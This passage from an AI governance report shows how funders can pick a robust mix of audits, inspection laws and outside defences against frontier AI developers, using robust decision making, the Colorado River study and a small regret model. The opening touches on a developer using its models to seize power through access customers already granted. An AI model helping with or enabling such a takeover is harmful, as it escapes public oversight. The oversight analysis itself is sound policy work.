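A company that used its models to seize power would be harder still to stop from outside. Its customers, possibly including government departments, would already have given the models access to their systems, so there might be no intrusion to detect. DNA screening and outbreak detection would matter only if the company used a biological weapon. Public bodies could protect essential services by using more than one supplier and keeping enough trained staff to run those services without the company's models, but this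 would not stop the company.

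## Putting a portfolio together and deciding when to change it

Inspections, legal powers and outside defences fail in different circumstances, so a funder that cannot tell how a developer will behave needs more than one of them. These investments affect one another's value, which makes choosing a mixture harder than scoring each one separately. For example, a legal power to act makes audits more valuable but is worth little if nobody finds anything to act on. The best mixture also changes as the funder learns more about the developers.

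### The steps of robust decision making

Robust decision making is a way to choose such a mixture without first agreeing on a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND, where analysts had argued in the early 1980s about computer simulations of war. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the outcome while the British fleet was still at sea. The supporters declined because they thought the models were useful for insight, not prediction. Robust decision making uses models of this kind to look for ways a plan could fail.

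It has five steps:

1. The analysts and the people who must decide list the levers they control, the uncertainties they don't control, the relations that connect both to results, and the measures by which they will judge those results. For AI, a lever might be the audit budget, an uncertainty might be whether a developer obeys an order, and a measure might be the share of breaches that somebody stops.
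2. They run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertainties.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option misses its target. Statistical software can often reduce thousands of failures to a short description, such as "average river flow below a certain level".
4. They compare what each option gives up, and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before they changed their choice.
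5. They revise the options to deal with the failures they found, and run everything again.

The last step includes trying to disprove one's own conclusion. In an early application to climate policy, analysts compared taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures. They concluded that combining the two was the safest choice unless climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. While they wrote their paper, a program searched for a future that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

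An option is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Analysts can measure performance by regret or against a fixed target, and the choice of measure can change how the options rank, so the method doesn't resolve conflicts between decision rules, though it does show people which assumptions they disagree about.

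### The Colorado River

The largest recent application concerns the Colorado River, which supplies 40 million people in the western United States. The rules for running its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. In January the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, compared possible replacements in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The bureau had tried for two decades to improve its forecasts of the river's flow, with little success, so it tested each set of rules in 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs.

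The futures used to test a portfolio need to vary enough to expose its weaknesses. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the agency began with 200 flow sequences from recent records, climate models and a scenario of long-term drying. A program then added 200 more from two larger collections, each time choosing the sequence least like those already chosen. Someone testing AI policies could likewise keep adding the kind of breach least like those already considered.

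The table gives some of the results. The reservoir levels in it are slightly above the levels at which the dams would stop generating electricity. Flows are in millions of acre-feet a year, and a million acre-feet is about 1.2 cubic kilometres.

| Option | Futures in which Powell always stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Mead always stays above 975 feet | 20-year average flow at or below which Powell would probably fail |
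|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 20% | 25% | 18.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 25% | 58% | 13.1 |
| Supply Driven (two versions) | 24% | 71% or 80% | 13.9 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 75% | 9.7 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 79% | 9.0 |

The last column is the most useful because people who disagree about the climate can use it to discuss the same number. The river's average flow over the 20 years to 2025 was 12.7 million acre-feet. If that continued, Lake Powell would probably fall too low at least once under the first three options but not under the last two. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the average for the last seven years at only 10.3 million acre-feet, close to the level at which even Enhanced Coordination would fail.

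The two most protective options also impose the largest cuts on water users in dry years. The Bureau of Reclamation did not name a preferred option because the seven states sharing the river had not agreed on one. The simulation software, RiverWare (2026), also ran the 400 flow sequences for the final version of the study. In August the U.S. Department of the Interior announced rules for just two years, within a ten-year framework for deciding what comes next (*Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). By December, according to the Colorado River Research Group, talks between the states had failed and Nevada had gone to court, joined by Arizona.

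The analysis showed fairly clearly which rules would hold up in a drought, but it could not make anyone accept less water. A funder who commissions a similar study of AI policy should expect the same limit. A developer that would lose from the most robust option won't agree to it just because it did well in a simulation.

### What analysts have done for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for frontier developers' promises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews predictions of when AI will match people at most kinds of work. It recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate, and asking how those forecasts would change under different policies. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites the literature on robust decision making, but its proposed registry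 relies on scenarios that a panel would write by hand.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND tabletop exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an emergency that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Such exercises can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act. But a group can discuss only a few scenarios in a day, and the organisers choose them.

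The gap exists partly because AI policy has nothing like the river model. The Bureau of Reclamation has flow records going back to 1906, while the record of AI commitments covers about three years. Developers, unlike rivers, also change their behaviour depending on who is watching. A large simulation might therefore make guesses look more precise than they are. A small model that a reader can check by hand is still useful because it can show which guesses matter.

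### A small model of detection and action

Suppose that a breach does no harm if somebody outside the responsible team sees it and somebody then makes the developer correct it. Audits see 30% of breaches, whistleblowers report 20% and compute monitoring reveals 25%. If these channels work independently, the chance that at least one of them catches a breach is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.58

The chance of stopping the breach is this figure multiplied by the chance that action follows. A careless developer corrects 90% of the breaches that outsiders point out, so 0.58 × 0.9, or about 52%, of its breaches are stopped. For an opportunistic developer, the model uses a 14% chance of action, the share of significant findings to which companies publicly responded in the Belfer Center study, so only about 8% of its breaches are stopped.

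A funder can afford one of three options. It can double the share of breaches that audits detect, to 60%. It can support a law that raises the chance of action against an opportunistic developer to 60%. Or it can do half of each, which raises the share detected to 45% and the chance of action to 37%. The table shows how much each option adds to the share of breaches stopped.

| Option | Added with a careless developer | Added with an opportunistic developer | Largest regret |
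|---|---|---|---|
| Better audits | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.242 |
| Stronger law | 0 | 0.267 | 0.162 |
| Half of each | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.100 |

Splitting investment between better audits and the law is never the best option, but it has the smallest regret. Better audits have almost no effect on an opportunistic developer, which ignores most of what they find, and the law has no effect on a careless developer, which was already correcting its mistakes.

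With an opportunistic developer, the split also adds 0.167, which is more than 0.146, the midpoint between 0.025 and 0.267. This is because audits and legal powers are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Before the law, better audits stop an extra 2.5% of the opportunistic developer's breaches. After the law, the same audits stop an extra 10.8%, because the developer has to act on more of the findings. A funder that evaluated audits before the law existed might reject them as useless, even though they would be useful a year later.

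A funder willing to estimate the probability that the developer is careless can use expected value instead. The split is then best only if that probability is between about 55% and 64%. The law alone is best below that range, and audits alone are best above it. The main reasons to split the money are therefore not knowing the probability or having to satisfy people who disagree about it.

It may also be impossible to fund half a law, and the money might instead pay for a campaign with an even chance of success. On average the result is the same, but the funder would end up stopping either 40% or 9% of the opportunistic developer's breaches. A foundation that supports several campaigns can accept that risk more easily than a government with a single bill before its legislature.

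### Trying to break the result

The model assumes the channels work independently, which is doubtful because a single dismissal can silence both whistleblowers and an auditor's sources. Suppose an opportunistic developer retaliates, which cuts whistleblowing from 20% to 5% and halves what audits find, however much the funder spends on them. Outsiders then learn of 39% of its breaches instead of 58%, and the law adds 0.181 instead of 0.267. The split still has the smallest regret, at 0.081, but every option now protects the public less from this developer.

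Channels can also overlap because some breaches are easier to spot than others. In the extreme case, whistleblowers and compute monitoring catch only breaches that audits would have caught anyway, so outsiders see 30% of all breaches. Doubling the audits then doubles the share that outsiders see, and better audits have the smallest regret, at 0.096, compared with 0.135 for the split and 0.270 for the law. The overlap is probably only partial, since an employee often knows things that no document contains. A funder could learn more about it by checking how many known breaches came to light through only one channel.

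The three options cost the same in the model, but a law may be much harder to obtain than a larger audit contract. If the money raised the chance of action to only 32%, rather than 60%, better audits would do as well as the split, and below 32% they would do better. If instead the money raised audits to only 50%, perhaps because there are too few competent auditors to hire, the law alone would narrowly beat the split.

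The 14% figure is the weakest number in the model because it comes from the public responses of all kinds of developers, not just opportunistic ones. The split would still have the smallest regret if an opportunistic developer corrected none of the breaches that outsiders found, but better audits would do better if it corrected more than about 35%. A funder therefore only needs enough evidence to tell whether the true figure is above or below about a third.

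So far each test has changed one number at a time. Robust decision making changes them together, and three values for each of three uncertainties give 27 futures, few enough for a spreadsheet:

- audits see 50%, 60% or 70% of breaches after the extra spending;
- an opportunistic developer acts on 5%, 14% or 40% of findings before the law;
- it acts on 45%, 60% or 80% of them after the law.

The split has the smallest regret in 17 of these futures, the law alone in five and better audits alone in five. Audits alone do best only where the developer already acts on 40% of findings and the law raises that to 60% at most. In four of the five futures where the law alone does best, the extra money brings audits only to 50%. Before spending anything, the funder should therefore find out how often developers fix what outsiders report and how many good auditors it could hire.

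The next step is to revise the options. With the original numbers, giving about 45% of the money to audits and 55% to the law lowers the largest regret from 0.100 to 0.089. The numbers are too rough for such a small gain to matter much.

Suppose the funder also considers a deceptive developer, one that hides so much that audits and whistleblowers each detect only 5% of its breaches, while compute monitoring still detects 25%. The split still has the smallest regret, but even the full law would leave about 80% of this developer's breaches unstopped. The regret figures don't show this, so the funder also has to look beyond its list, for example to hardware-backed proof or to defences outside the companies.

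The model also counts a late test and a stolen AI model as equally bad, and it leaves out false alarms and any breaches the law might deter. Including deterrence would favour the law, and including false alarms would count against whichever channel produced most of them.

### What to buy first

A funder doesn't have to buy the whole portfolio at once, but it should start early on anything that takes longer to build than the warning it is likely to get. A developer may drop a promise within weeks of a rival's launch, while most measures in the strongest bill before Congress would take 18 months to start. If hiring and training inspectors took another year, the government would need to begin two and a half years before it needed them.

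Legal authority to inspect and to order corrections therefore comes first, along with a small permanent staff, training for evaluators, and research on hardware-backed proof. Training has to start early because evaluators can't become experienced in a month, however much is spent. Outbreak detection and software repair can also start now, and so can cheap work that relies on goodwill, such as improving a willing developer's monitoring.

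Measures that are hard to reverse can wait. A general halt, a fixed legal test for loss of control and a large long-term investment in one developer would all be serious mistakes if the funder had misjudged the situation. An antitrust waiver for a joint pause should wait until someone can check the companies' compute. Preparation for these measures can start in the meantime, and it is often cheap. Suppose keeping an emergency procedure ready, with trained staff and a draft court order, costs $10 million a year and would prevent $500 million of harm in an emergency. The preparation pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above 2% a year.

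An earlier Colorado water study, completed in 2012, tested this kind of staging across 23,508 futures. It included plans to build new supplies only when reservoir levels and recent river flows fell below set limits. These plans had less regret than either building everything or changing nothing, but they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Setting the limits to start building sooner prevented more shortages but cost more. No set of limits avoids both mistakes, so the funder has to decide which one it would rather risk.

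### Which events should change the portfolio

A trigger is an event that the funder has agreed in advance will change its spending. It is most useful when someone other than the developer can observe it and the wording leaves little to argue about. The numbers in the table are suggestions.

| What to watch | Move money towards legal powers and inspection if | Move money towards cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
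| Fixes | Outsiders can confirm fixes for less than 35% of a year's significant findings | They can confirm fixes for more than 50% of at least 50 findings |
| Evaluators' access | The developer ends it early, or removes evidence on which the evaluators' conclusion depends | A law or contract guarantees it for at least three years |
| Compute | Chip and power records imply more than three times the declared total, and the developer can't explain why within 30 days | Inspectors match the logs to independent measurements two years in a row |
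| Costly promises | The developer drops a safety rule within 60 days of a rival's launch | It holds back a saleable model for three months while a rival sells a similar one, and evaluators confirm the reason |
| Treatment of staff | It dismisses someone who spoke to an evaluator and won't show an independent investigator the evidence | It publishes the number and outcome of internal reports, and an outsider certifies the system |

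The 35% threshold is the point in the model at which better audits overtake the split. The threshold in the other direction is higher because a developer with a true rate of 35% could easily show 40% or 45% by chance in a sample of 50 findings, but would rarely show more than 50%. The factor of three for compute allows for honest errors in outside estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

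Some of these events may already have happened. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 would meet the condition on staff unless the company lets an independent investigator see its evidence. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would not count as keeping a costly promise, because a successor came out within weeks. METR's access to Anthropic is generous, but no law or contract is known to guarantee it for three years. The compute trigger can't work yet, because developers don't have to declare a total to compare with the records.

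One warning sign can make a careless developer look opportunistic. Suppose that in any year each of the five signs independently has a 20% chance of appearing with a careless developer and a 60% chance with an opportunistic one. A funder that moved its money after one sign would do so in 67% of years with the careless developer and 99% with the opportunistic one. If it waited for two signs, the figures would be 26% and 91%, and for three, 6% and 68%. A sensible rule is to investigate after one sign, move money after two, and reserve the most expensive measures for three or more.

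This calculation assumes that the signs appear independently, but a developer that retaliates can suppress several at once. If employees stop talking and evaluators lose access, fewer bad findings will reach the public. A funder should therefore treat a sudden silence as a reason to look harder, especially at a company that used to disclose its mistakes.

Moving towards cooperation calls for more caution than moving away from it, because a deceptive developer can imitate most of the good signs. The funder can reduce inspections while keeping the legal right to inspect and a core of trained staff. If it turns out to be wrong, it can increase them again within weeks, rather than spending years rebuilding after the law has lapsed and the inspectors have left.

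Developers may also satisfy the triggers without becoming safer. A company that knows the 50% threshold could fix many trivial faults and leave the serious ones. To prevent this, evaluators should decide which findings count as significant before the company responds. Some checks should also stay unannounced.

A funder may also break its own promise to change course under pressure. Officials may not want to admit that a partnership has failed, and a foundation's staff may have friends at the company it is supposed to stop supporting. The two-year limit on the new Colorado rules helps because the U.S. Department of the Interior will have to decide again, whether or not anyone wants to reopen the subject. An AI funder can likewise give each grant an end date, publish its triggers for changing course, and let an outside panel decide when a developer has met one.
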